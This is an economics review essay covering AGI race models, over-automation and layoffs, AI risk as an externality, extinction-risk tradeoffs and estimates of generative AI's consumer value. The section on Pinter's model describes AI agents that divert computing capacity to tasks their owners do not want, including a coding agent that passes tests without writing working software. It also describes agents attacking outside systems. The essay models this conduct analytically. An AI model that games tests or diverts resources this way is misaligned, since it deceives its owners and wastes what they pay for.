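*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. These firms gain speed by reducing safety, whereas Gan's labs do so at their customers' expense.

Splitting the same total resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. The speed result is stronger than Gan's because the number of firms matters even though entrants bring no new resources. The findings also differ from Polborn's earlier paper, in which two rivals are the worst case.

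Beyond a critical number of firms, the firms race to build AGI even though each expects it to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing doom, in which case every firm loses 200, and the winner otherwise gains 100. Building it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it, staying out is worth −80, since the disaster would hit the firm regardless. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm in this position may as well take part and hope to win.

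Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the increase on safety. Once the number of firms passes the critical level, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI, but with few firms it could also make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

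One firm's restraint is also more effective here than in Gan's model. If a firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. UChicago Harris reports a similar argument for a public project that puts safety first. A government choosing between these policies would need to know how rivals respond to a slower lab, and neither model includes an empirical estimate of that response.

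### Two firms that can stop for good

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep it, so they can't react to one another during the race. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms watch each other and decide when to stop. Both develop at the same speed, and a firm that stops can't start again. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped. They still earn profits from what they have built.

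A firm keeps developing AI as long as its progress raises its profits at a faster rate than the hazard of disaster. It can treat its rival's technology as fixed when it makes this calculation. Once the hazard is high enough that a firm would stop if it were the only one still developing AI, each firm knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same. Neither then has a reason to continue, so this sets the latest possible stopping date. There is no equilibrium in which both firms stop before the date a firm would choose if its rival had never made any progress.

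One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far this can be from the joint-profit benchmark. If the rates are read as yearly, a firm's progress enlarges its own market by 30 percent a year and, when the firms are level, adds another 50 percentage points to its profit growth by winning share from the rival. The hazard of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and rises by about half each year. By their formulas, the latest stopping date is about 3.5 years, when the hazard has reached 80 percent a year. If both firms continue until then, the probability of disaster is 78 percent.

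Because gains in market share cancel out across the industry, firms that agreed on a common stopping date to maximize joint profit would stop after about one year, with a 22 percent probability of disaster. By that standard the race goes much too far, even though both firms are rational and observe everything. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for a latest date extends to more than two firms. If the example is extended in the same way, a third firm would push the date to about 3.9 years and ten firms to 4.5, so each added rival prolongs the race by less.

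If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind in the meantime and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. In another example, with a constant hazard of 100 percent a year, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years for this to happen. Delay alone may therefore be a minor problem when the danger is extreme and each firm knows the other is rational.

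Distrust is more harmful. In the same example, if each firm believes there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop, the outcome depends on how quickly it learns that the rival has stopped. If the news takes three years on average, the firms may still stop together at the outset, though they may also race forever. If it takes one year, they always race until disaster, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so both wait and neither stops. If it takes only three months, stopping first can be worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow, and the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 56 percent. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be harmful, even though a large enough improvement would undo that harm.

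These results depend on the danger ending when development stops. If existing AI stays dangerous, stopping doesn't remove the risk a firm already faces, so the firm weighs its gain from continuing against the growth in risk. A severe but constant danger then can't stop the race. Gan's model includes both kinds of danger, and each makes up half of the total when development runs at full speed.

### Two firms that can pause and resume

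Firms that can restart after stopping can punish a rival for cheating. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a full stop to a fixed maximum. Safety research, which the firms don't control, advances at a constant fraction, g, of that maximum. Development is safe as long as the more advanced firm does not get ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means advancing in step with safety research.

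A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Whether the firms race depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would make permanent racing as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does.

| Effective hazard | Possible outcomes among the two strategies |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | racing or pacing |
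| Above (1 − g)α | pacing |

The first cutoff is how much faster profits grow when both firms race instead of pacing. When risk is below this cutoff, both firms earn more by racing, so a planner who maximized their joint profit and chose only between these two options would also have them race. Racing at low risk therefore does not show that private choices differ from that planner's, though a planner who counted harm to outsiders might still prefer pacing.

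Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each races if it expects the other to. In one example in this range, a slight leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns about 1.5 percent less than if it keeps racing. Above the second cutoff, the risk is high enough that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

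In Fudenberg and Koh's model, voluntary restraint can hold because each firm can threaten to race if the other speeds up. The labs in Gan's model can't make this threat, so each would break a pledge to follow the common rule. Real labs can change speed and do respond to one another's releases, which favors Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. But their model has only two firms, and a threat to race may be harder to coordinate among five labs in several countries.

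Public statements by AI executives fit the middle range fairly well. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said such a pause would be hard to enforce. These statements are weak evidence, since an executive loses little by supporting a pause that isn't going to happen.

Labs can also use a model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag before a rival can see a firm's progress. A firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead during the lag and keep it after the rival starts to race. In the middle range of risk, pacing then holds only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators based at the labs who report on unreleased models could shorten the lag. At low risk, pacing fails however short the lag is, because both firms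 earn more by racing.

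## The AI Layoff Trap: firms that automate away their own customers

AI labs that race put one another at risk. Companies that only use AI can also hurt one another, because the workers they replace are other companies' customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work out how much more this leads firms to automate with existing AI than would maximize their combined profits.

### A firm's share of the lost spending

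The model has N identical firms in one sector, where people do all the tasks at first. Each task a firm automates saves it s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Once the firm has automated a fraction α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs kα.

Laid-off workers replace part of their income through new jobs or government support, but they spend less than before. For each automated task, the sector's sales fall by

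ℓ = wage × share of lost income that nothing replaces × share of income spent in the sector

All firms sell the same amount at the same price, so each bears 1/N of this loss. A firm automates until the saving on the next task no longer covers its integration cost and the firm's own lost sales, which means s − ℓ/N − kα = 0. Firms that chose one rate together to maximize joint profit would count the whole loss, so they would stop at s − ℓ − kα = 0. If both answers lie between 0 and 1,

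market rate = (s − ℓ/N)/k

cooperative rate = (s − ℓ)/k

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

A firm chooses the market rate of automation whether it expects its rivals to lay off everyone or no one, so foreseeing the layoffs doesn't prevent them.

Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30. Workers spend half their income in the sector and replace 30 percent of the wages they lose to automation. Automating a task then saves a firm $70 but reduces the sector's sales by $35. With a great many firms, each ignores almost all of that loss and automates until integrating AI into the next task would cost $70. Firms that maximized joint profit would stop when that integration cost reached $35, so the market automates at twice the cooperative rate.

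The levels depend on k, which is $100 in the table, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's charts. The last two columns come from applying their formulas to these values.

| Firms | Tasks automated | Rise in joint profit per $100 of original wages | Workers' income per $100 of original wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the cooperative rate) | 35% | $6.10 | $76 |
| 2 | 53% | $4.60 | $63 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.60 | $55 |
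| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51 |

More competition widens the gap because a firm with more rivals bears less of the loss it causes. With very many firms, integration costs and lost sales use up the entire saving. Owners are then no better off than before AI, and workers have lost about half their income.

Owners can even end up worse off. If integration is free, if workers spend 90 percent of their income in the sector, and if nothing replaces the income they lose, each automated task saves the firm $70 but costs the sector $90. With two firms, each would bear $45 of that loss, which is less than the $70 it saves, so both would automate everything and end up $20 per task poorer than if neither had.

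### When wages fall

Layoffs may push wages down, which makes replacing the remaining workers less worthwhile. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with seven firms in which the wage falls by half a percent for each percentage point of automation. In this example, their planner who counts workers' income gives it a weight of 0.3.

| | Fixed wage | Falling wage |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.65 | 0.44 |
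| Cooperative rate | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Planner with weight 0.3 on workers | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The falling wage narrows the gap between the market and the cooperative rate from 30 percentage points to 18. But both benchmarks treat the wage as given, which is an odd assumption for a decision-maker who controls the whole sector. By the same formulas, seven firms that accounted for their joint effect on wages would automate about 36 percent of tasks, because cheaper labor raises their profits, and the gap would shrink to 8 points. A planner who cares about workers would still automate very little.

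### Why only a tax closes the gap

A universal basic income adds the same amount to a firm's sales whatever the firm does, and a tax on profits takes the same fraction at every rate of automation, so neither changes the firm's best rate of automation. A basic income could widen the gap if higher profits attracted more firms into the sector.

Other policies help only partly. If workers received nearly all the profits, seven firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks, because much of what workers spend goes to other companies or leaves the sector. If six of the seven agreed to maximize their combined profit, they would automate 40 percent and the seventh would still automate 65 percent. Each of the six would also gain by breaking the agreement.

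A tax on each automated task can make a firm pay for the sales its rivals lose. The tax that does this is ℓ(1 − 1/N) per task, or $30 with seven firms, and it lowers the market's automation rate to 35 percent. Reaching the planner's rate of 5 percent in the table would take a $60 tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the authorities would have to measure automation and that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

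Retraining would also close the gap if it let workers recover all their lost income. If they ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little, since most of the extra spending would go to rivals. The conclusion that only a tax works therefore depends on the judgment that retraining cannot restore all the lost income. Past layoffs support that judgment, since displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

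### Who gains from the lower prices

Output per task is fixed in the baseline, so firms produce and sell as much after layoffs as before. Lower spending reduces only the price. Customers who still have their incomes get the same goods for less, but this gain is not included in joint profit or in the objective of the planner who gives weight to workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call over-automation a deadweight loss, which is true for owners and workers taken together but not necessarily for everyone.

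A welfare planner would instead compare the cost of AI with what the worker could produce elsewhere. If the 30 percent of income that workers recover comes from new jobs and matches what they produce there, a displaced worker adds $30 of output. The AI also costs $30, so with integration costs this planner would automate nothing (leaving aside the value of free time). If everyone found an equally good job, the planner and the market would both automate 70 percent. The market still automates too much when displaced workers do badly, but now because their old wage is higher than what their time is worth elsewhere. The same is true for a monopolist, so competition matters less than in the original argument.

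More productive AI makes the choice of benchmark matter more. Suppose sales are worth $150 per task before automation, and AI produces 20 percent more per task than a person. Each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals by producing more, so seven firms automate 83 percent of tasks, but their gains cancel out because they all expand. The cooperative rate stays at 35 percent, since total spending hasn't changed and the extra goods only lower the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure understates what consumers gain from this.

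The model also assumes all firms are alike. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) compares two reasons why laid-off workers might recover less of their income: too many people are looking for jobs at once, or automation at their own employer has eroded their skills. The market rate, the cooperative rate and the tax are the same in both cases if firms are identical, but skill erosion causes the larger total loss when firms automate at different rates.

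### Where the money goes

In the baseline, owners spend nothing in the sector. If they spend half their profits there, the same share as workers, seven firms automate 61 percent instead of 65. The gap stays wide mainly because the money that firms pay for AI and its integration also leaves the sector. If the people who receive that money spent half of it there too, layoffs would no longer reduce the sector's sales. The trap therefore requires a substantial amount of money to leave the firms' market.

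That is plausible for one sector or one town. In a whole economy, the money goes to someone else, and the result depends on whether they spend it, invest it or try to save it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think looking at a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study the same demand externality in an economy with a central bank. In their example, automation raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 43 percent. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output falls by about 7 percent by their formula, even though the economy could produce more than before. If it keeps everyone employed instead, output eventually rises by an assumed 10 percent, and workers consume less at first but more in the long run. The bank may have to accept some inflation at first and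 may later need a negative interest rate. Whether firms run short of customers depends heavily on policy, which the Layoff Trap model leaves out.

Prices adjust freely in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), so there is no slump of this kind. Automation can still lower long-run consumption and the capital stock if it makes old equipment obsolete, pushes workers into lower-skilled jobs and benefits only a few owners. With larger productivity gains and broader ownership, it raises both. Bayraktar uses rough indicators to place the United States near the boundary between these scenarios, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

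In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects to predicting the fate of 160 million workers from a handful of software companies. He is criticizing an essay that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite, but his objection also applies to reading their model as a forecast. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs are not yet large enough for falling profits to reveal the trap. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, but this group is too small to change total consumer spending much.

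### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can be excessive even if no firm loses customers. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models displaced workers who need time to move to new jobs and can borrow little in the meantime. Suppose a project costs a worker $10,000 this year and raises incomes by $11,000 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the project looks worthwhile. But a worker who has already cut back on food and rent may value $10,000 now far more than $11,000 later, and the firm doesn't take this into account.

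The government in their model can tax automation but can't fully make up for the missing loans. It slows automation to improve efficiency, even if it has no preference for redistribution, and welfare rises by 4 percent. The gains are still important when social insurance is generous. The distortion doesn't depend on rivalry between firms, so a monopolist would also automate too fast. This argument for slowing automation is therefore more robust than the Layoff Trap's. However, the gain comes from spreading the change over more years, and better access to credit would presumably reduce the need to slow automation.

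### Automation because everyone else automates

In the Layoff Trap, a firm's best choice is the same whatever other firms do, but in *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), a local service firm's best choice depends on what the others do. A firm rents AI by usage, so it pays little when customers are scarce, but it must pay a human team however many customers it has. People who work with AI earn the firm more from each additional customer than AI alone does.

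Under Banerjee and Wang's central figures, a firm with a $100 payroll has a market of $261 if all firms keep their teams. Keeping its full team then earns the firm an extra 15 percent of that market, or about $39. If AI could replace 37.5 percent of the team, automating would save $37.50, so the firm keeps its workers. But if all firms automate, lost wages shrink the market to about $238 and the extra earnings to less than $36, so each firm prefers to automate. Either outcome can sustain itself, and expectations can determine which one occurs.

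Banerjee and Wang judge outcomes by total surplus in the local economy, which includes buyers' gains and the value of workers' time but counts payments to a distant AI company as a loss. By this measure, keeping the teams is better whenever both outcomes are possible. They propose a lasting tax or subsidy to correct firms' incentives, plus temporary support if firms are stuck in the automated outcome. In "The AI Layoff Trap", by contrast, firms would return to the market rate of automation as soon as the tax ended.

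With the central figures, two outcomes are possible only if AI can replace between 36 and 39 percent of the team. This narrow range shrinks if wages adjust or laid-off workers quickly find other local jobs. A self-fulfilling wave of automation is therefore possible in some services, but unlikely across most of the economy at any one time.

### What over-automation does to spending on AI

Over-automation could raise or lower investment in AI itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest only that racing firms may favor AI that replaces workers over AI that helps them, but their numbers allow a rough inference about total investment. Seven firms spend $19.50 on AI per $100 of original wages at the market rate of automation and $10.50 at the cooperative rate, so AI companies sell them 86 percent more at the market rate.

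Falling incomes would reduce AI purchases, but the baseline model omits this effect because its firms never cut production. Sales, which start at $150 per task, are about 8 percent lower at the market rate than at the cooperative rate. If firms cut production in line with sales, AI purchases would still be about 70 percent higher at the market rate. Sales would have to be 46 percent lower to cancel the increase. The trap therefore probably brings AI companies more revenue in the short run, and some of it could pay for chips and research.

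The effect on investment could fade or reverse later. Investors fund data centers because they expect future sales, which the demand bottlenecks that Rungcharoenkitkul describes could reduce. Fornaro and Wolf find that the two forces cancel exactly for investment if the real interest rate is fixed, while a full-employment policy produces an investment boom. They model capital in general rather than AI specifically, so this is only indirect evidence. An automation tax would have a clearer effect. The $30 tax that brings seven firms to the cooperative rate would cut their AI purchases by almost half, leaving AI companies less revenue to spend on the next generation of models.

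## Misaligned or misused AI as a cost that investors ignore

Companies that replace workers with AI hurt one another by shrinking the market they share. AI can also harm people who have no dealings with the company running it, such as when an AI agent damages computer systems that many firms rely on. A welfare planner who counts this harm may want less AI than the market builds, even if no firm is racing its rivals for a prize.

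### What the agents do with the capacity

Pinter models many small firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity from useful work to a task that the owner does not want. A coding agent, for example, may use computing power to pass tests without writing software that works. The owner then hires workers to go with the useful capacity. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unwanted task, and the owner can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until

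m × (profit from one more useful unit) = score from one more diverted unit

Here m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after a possible loss that hits everyone. If total diversion is X, this common loss occurs with probability

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

and leaves people with a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q. The parameter ξ sets how dangerous diversion is.

Pinter gives two reasons why diversion at one firm could harm others. Agents may attack outside systems, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Harm can also spread through shared systems without an attack. For example, researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals right after one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

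### How wages restrain diversion

When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make the remaining useful capacity more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return capacity to useful work. In one of Pinter's examples, output rises by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in useful AI and by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent increase in labor. With these values, halving the useful capacity raises the profit from another unit of it by 59 percent if wages stay fixed, and by 74 percent once wages have fallen.

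Shared risk weakens this restraint. The agent earns credit for passing a test today whatever happens later, so a common loss destroys income but not the agent's score. If agents expect more diversion elsewhere, they expect firms to keep less of their profit. Useful work then counts for less, so they divert more too.

In an extreme example, where the loss destroys 99 percent of output, expectations can decide the outcome. If agents expect little diversion, they divert 3 percent of capacity, and the probability of the loss is about 14 percent. If they expect a lot, they divert 87 percent, and the loss is almost certain. A third equilibrium, at 35 percent, is unstable because small errors in expectations grow. There would be only one equilibrium if the loss reduced the agent's score as much as it reduces profits.

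### Three gaps between private and social returns

Before the agents act, owners decide how much capacity to install. Each owner foresees what its own agent will do but takes wages and the probability of a common loss as given. The planner gives no weight to the agents' scores. It chooses only the amount of capacity, because it can control the agents no better than the owners can.

Let μ be the return an owner expects from one more unit of capacity, as a share of output. Let k₀ be the proportional rise in output when all firms expand and wages adjust, and k the rise once the risk of a loss adjusts too. With β as the discount factor, the social return differs from the private return by the sum of

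price effect = β(k₀ − μ)

AI incentive effect = β(k − k₀)

direct risk effect = β × ln ρ × (rise in q per unit of capacity)

The price effect arises because firms bid up wages when they all expand. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any one owner expects. The wage increase itself only moves income from owners to workers. The AI incentive effect is the further diversion that occurs when a common loss becomes more likely and useful work is worth less. The direct risk effect is the greater chance of losing income, and it is negative because ln ρ is negative.

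In the one-sector economy, all three effects are negative, provided that agents respond to an expected one-unit rise in total diversion by diverting less than one additional unit. When owners have invested the amount that is privately best for them, they gain nothing from the last unit of investment. A small cut by every firm therefore reduces owners' private gains very little, but lowers diversion and risk for everyone.

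In Pinter's illustration, firms install one unit of capacity, while the planner installs 0.86. The last bit of the firms' capacity costs 0.200 per unit, measured in household utility, but its social benefit is only 0.141. Because installation costs rise with the square of capacity, the market spends about 1.35 times as much as the planner. This is not far below the 1.5 times in the BIS baseline, even though Pinter's firms aren't competing for a dominant position. The parameters are illustrative, so the similarity doesn't support either figure.

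The price effect is the weakest part of the argument because it disappears if owners hire workers before the agents divide the capacity. Each owner then considers how hiring will restrain its own agent. The two risk effects remain, and a small cut in capacity still raises welfare. If owners could prevent all diversion, all three effects would disappear and the market would choose the planner's capacity.

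Owners can also pay to check agents' work, for example with hidden tests. In the model, moving a little money from capacity to checking raises welfare. Adding checks without cutting capacity may not raise it, because the extra useful work raises wages and makes further useful work less profitable.

### Software and devices

Adding a second sector can reverse the result. Suppose people buy a product that combines software with a device, and firms in both sectors use AI agents. When device makers install more capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, so the AI agents in the software sector move some of their existing capacity back to it.

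In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity and device agents divert 0.25 percent. The table shows the effects of small changes from the market's choice.

| | Software | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total diversion per extra unit of capacity | +0.634 | −0.021 |
| Change in welfare per extra unit of capacity | −0.066 | +0.011 |
| Change in welfare per unit of a charge on capacity | +0.029 | −0.007 |

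The market builds too much capacity for software and too little for devices. The price effect accounts for about 94 percent of the gain from expanding devices, so the underinvestment in devices hardly depends on catastrophe risk, but it does depend on how well one good can replace the other. With this example's labor share and an elasticity of substitution of 3.5 or more, expanding devices no longer reduces total diversion, and a small cut in either sector's capacity raises welfare.

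Pinter also tests 27 combinations of rewards for the agents. Expanding devices raises welfare in 25 of them, while a small equal charge on both sectors' capacity raises it in all 27. The case for a general cut is therefore stronger than the reversal might suggest, though the gain may be small. In the main example, a charge equal to 10 percent of the average marginal installation cost raises welfare by the equivalent of only a 0.047 percent increase in consumption.

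### Parameter values from AI models

Pinter has no data on how much capacity real agents divert, and instead asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, three times each, about a hypothetical 10,000 British software firms over one year. The central estimates of diversion without shared risk were 1 to 6.5 percent of capacity. If agents diverted a tenth of capacity, the estimated probability of a common loss was 0.5 to 2.5 percent, and the estimated loss was 10 to 20 percent of people's income.

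With these answers, the economy has only one equilibrium. Agents divert 1.0 to 6.6 percent of capacity, and the probability of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

This makes the model's assumptions explicit, but it has little value as evidence about real risk. The low diversion is mostly an input that the AI models supplied. They interpreted diversion differently, and Pinter could not verify the AI models' exact versions. Their agreement may also come from having learned from similar text. Two of the 36 alternative scenarios they offered imply loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent.

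The investment gap may not be small even if the central answers are right. Under Pinter's formulas, those answers imply that the social return to another unit of capacity is 15 to 46 percent below the private return. The gap is this wide because agents would divert about half of an additional unit, although they divert little of the capacity they already have. The share they would divert depends on how soon the agent's score levels off, which the survey did not cover. If the score levels off at a tenth of the assumed scale, agents divert only about a tenth of an additional unit, and the gap shrinks to between 2.5 and 8 percent. Data on what agents do with extra capacity would therefore be more useful than data on average diversion.

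### Waiting to learn about misuse

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study when each sector should switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove harmful. Investment in this model means adopting the new technology. The planner maximizes the discounted value of output minus damages, which could come from disinformation, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks.

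In the main example, a disaster has a 20 percent chance of happening and, if it does, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that use the new technology then can't switch back, and those sectors suffer yearly damage worth one to five times their output.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. By their formula, the 20 percent probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 uneventful years and 3 percent after 40. Waiting costs some output, but a sector that waits can't get stuck. The planner adopts the technology in a sector once

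Q_N − Q_O > pλs × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is this year's gain. On the right, p is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it then arrives, and s is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses, which is its old output plus any damage in excess of its new output. Damage is d times new output, r is the discount rate, 4 percent, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

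A firm follows the same rule but replaces d with the damage it bears itself, so it adopts sooner. In the example, firms count only the square root of d. A sector whose damage is four times its output therefore acts as if it were twice its output. With the old technology growing at 2 percent a year, the formulas give these times until every sector has adopted:

| Yearly growth of the new technology | Planner | Firms |
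|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 43 years | 31 years |
| 3.8% | 59 years | 40 years |

Faster improvement delays adoption because damage grows with the technology's abilities. A permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is equivalent to losing $71 today if it grows 2.6 percent a year, and $500 if it grows 3.8 percent a year. If the damage were smaller than the sector's output, faster improvement would instead speed up adoption.

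Firms can also adopt AI in the wrong order. Social media platforms may profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so they might adopt early even though the planner would have them wait longest. A uniform tax across sectors can slow adoption but can't change this order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily restricting AI use in the most dangerous sectors.

The finding that firms move too fast follows almost directly from assuming that they collect all the output from the new technology but bear only part of its damage. The argument for waiting also depends on society learning about the dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If use reveals the dangers, a planner might want early trials in a few sectors. If regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best.

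*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for cyber risk. If each dollar a firm loses costs others e dollars, the planner counts that loss as 1 + e dollars, so it deploys less AI than the firm does, and sometimes none.

### How much risk a planner accepts

A planner who counts catastrophe may still accept some risk in return for growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, works out how much. (This is the Charles Jones of Jones and Williams.) Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at rate g but carries a risk δ of human extinction. The planner continues as long as

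δ × v(c) ≤ g,  where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

The function v gives the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000 per person. This value rises as people get richer, so the planner eventually stops.

If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, the planner stops when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on η, the parameter in *GATE* for how fast extra consumption loses value.

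| η | Years of AI use | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.45 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

The second row applies Jones's formula to the default η in *GATE*, whose planner doesn't account for catastrophe. If δ is 2 percent, the planner in every row stops using AI at once, because 2 percent times 6 is more than 10 percent. Jones made up both values of δ to illustrate the tradeoff, so we can't use the table to decide how long to use AI. But it shows that planners who agree about the technology can choose very different levels of risk.

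If AI raised growth to 10 percent and also halved the death rate, a planner with η at 2 would accept a one-time extinction risk of 29 percent, compared with 4.9 percent without the health gains. The health gains make such a difference because they improve survival, which doesn't lose value as people get richer. But the calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. A planner who considers extinction worse would accept less risk.

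Such a planner may also want to invest more in reducing AI's existential risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on this is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

### Harm and uncollected value

These models leave out the value that AI companies create but don't collect, which harm has to outweigh before the market invests too much.

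Suppose firms keep 20 percent of the value they create. They invest until the last dollar earns them $1, at which point it creates $5 of value for society. The planner wants less investment only if that dollar also causes more than $4 of expected harm to others. More generally, if firms keep a share s, the expected harm must exceed 1/s − 1 dollars. This threshold is higher when firms keep less of the value, and faulty software or ordinary misuse may not cause enough harm to reach it.

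Even a small risk of mass death can make a planner who counts it want less AI investment than the market provides. If firms keep only a fifth of the value they create, another $1 trillion of investment that just breaks even for them gives everyone else $4 trillion in benefits. At Jones's value of about $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If the investment raised the probability of a catastrophe that killed all of them by more than 0.12 percentage points, the expected harm would exceed those benefits.

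## What AI companies keep and spend: the market of 2025 and 2026

The smaller the share of AI's value that companies keep, the more harm AI has to do before they invest more than a welfare planner would. Nobody has measured that share directly, but user surveys and company accounts give a rough idea of it. The accounts also show how much companies spend, but not whether they spend because AI is productive or because their rivals are spending.

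### What access to AI is worth to its users

Most people pay little or nothing for AI chatbots, so sales are a poor measure of what the tools are worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The results cover 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

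From the answers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate what share of users would refuse each amount. The area under that curve, up to $500, is the average payment a user would need. In March 2026 it came to $124.50 a month, and they multiply it by the number of adult users:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The same calculation for July 2025, with $98 and 98.8 million users, gives $116 billion. These totals are consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Someone who gives up the tools also saves any subscription fee, so the answers are net of the price.

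Nguyen tracks the estimate on a web page, *What is generative AI worth?*, and puts generative AI's value at $183 billion for July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. All of the growth since March came from new users. The average value per user fell slightly.

The median user valued the tools at $11.40 a month in March 2026, up from about $3.40 the summer before but far below the average of $124.50. If every user valued AI at the median, the yearly total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. Of the respondents offered $500, 12 percent refused. If each of them counts for exactly $500, they contribute $60 of the average. Only about a seventh of the sample saw that offer, so this part of the estimate is based on a few dozen answers to a hypothetical question.

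The total could be too low, since people who refuse $500 may need much more, or too high, since nobody had to give anything up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect any such bias to be similar in each survey, which makes the growth in surplus more believable than its level.

### Why revenue over value is not a clean share

For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the US surplus of $116.2 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion. Revenue would then be 11 percent of the total value (14.2 out of 14.2 + 116.2). The true US share should be lower, because the revenue figure covers the whole world while the surplus covers only the United States. The revenue figure is also uncertain, because it comes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner of "end-user" spending on generative AI models, which may well include spending by businesses.

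A similar comparison is possible for mid-2026. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, and about half of it now comes from consumers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. Consumer revenue is therefore roughly $20 billion a year, or 10 percent of the sum of that revenue and the $183 billion surplus. This share includes OpenAI's customers abroad and leaves out every other company, so its closeness to the 2025 ratio is partly coincidence.

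Neither ratio measures appropriability. People who use AI for free add to the surplus but not to revenue. If a company starts charging them or showing them advertisements, its share rises even though AI has become no more useful. Work use also distorts the ratios. Nearly half of the March respondents used AI for work, so their answers probably include some of its value there, but consumer revenue excludes the fees their employers pay, and the surplus excludes the employers' own gains.

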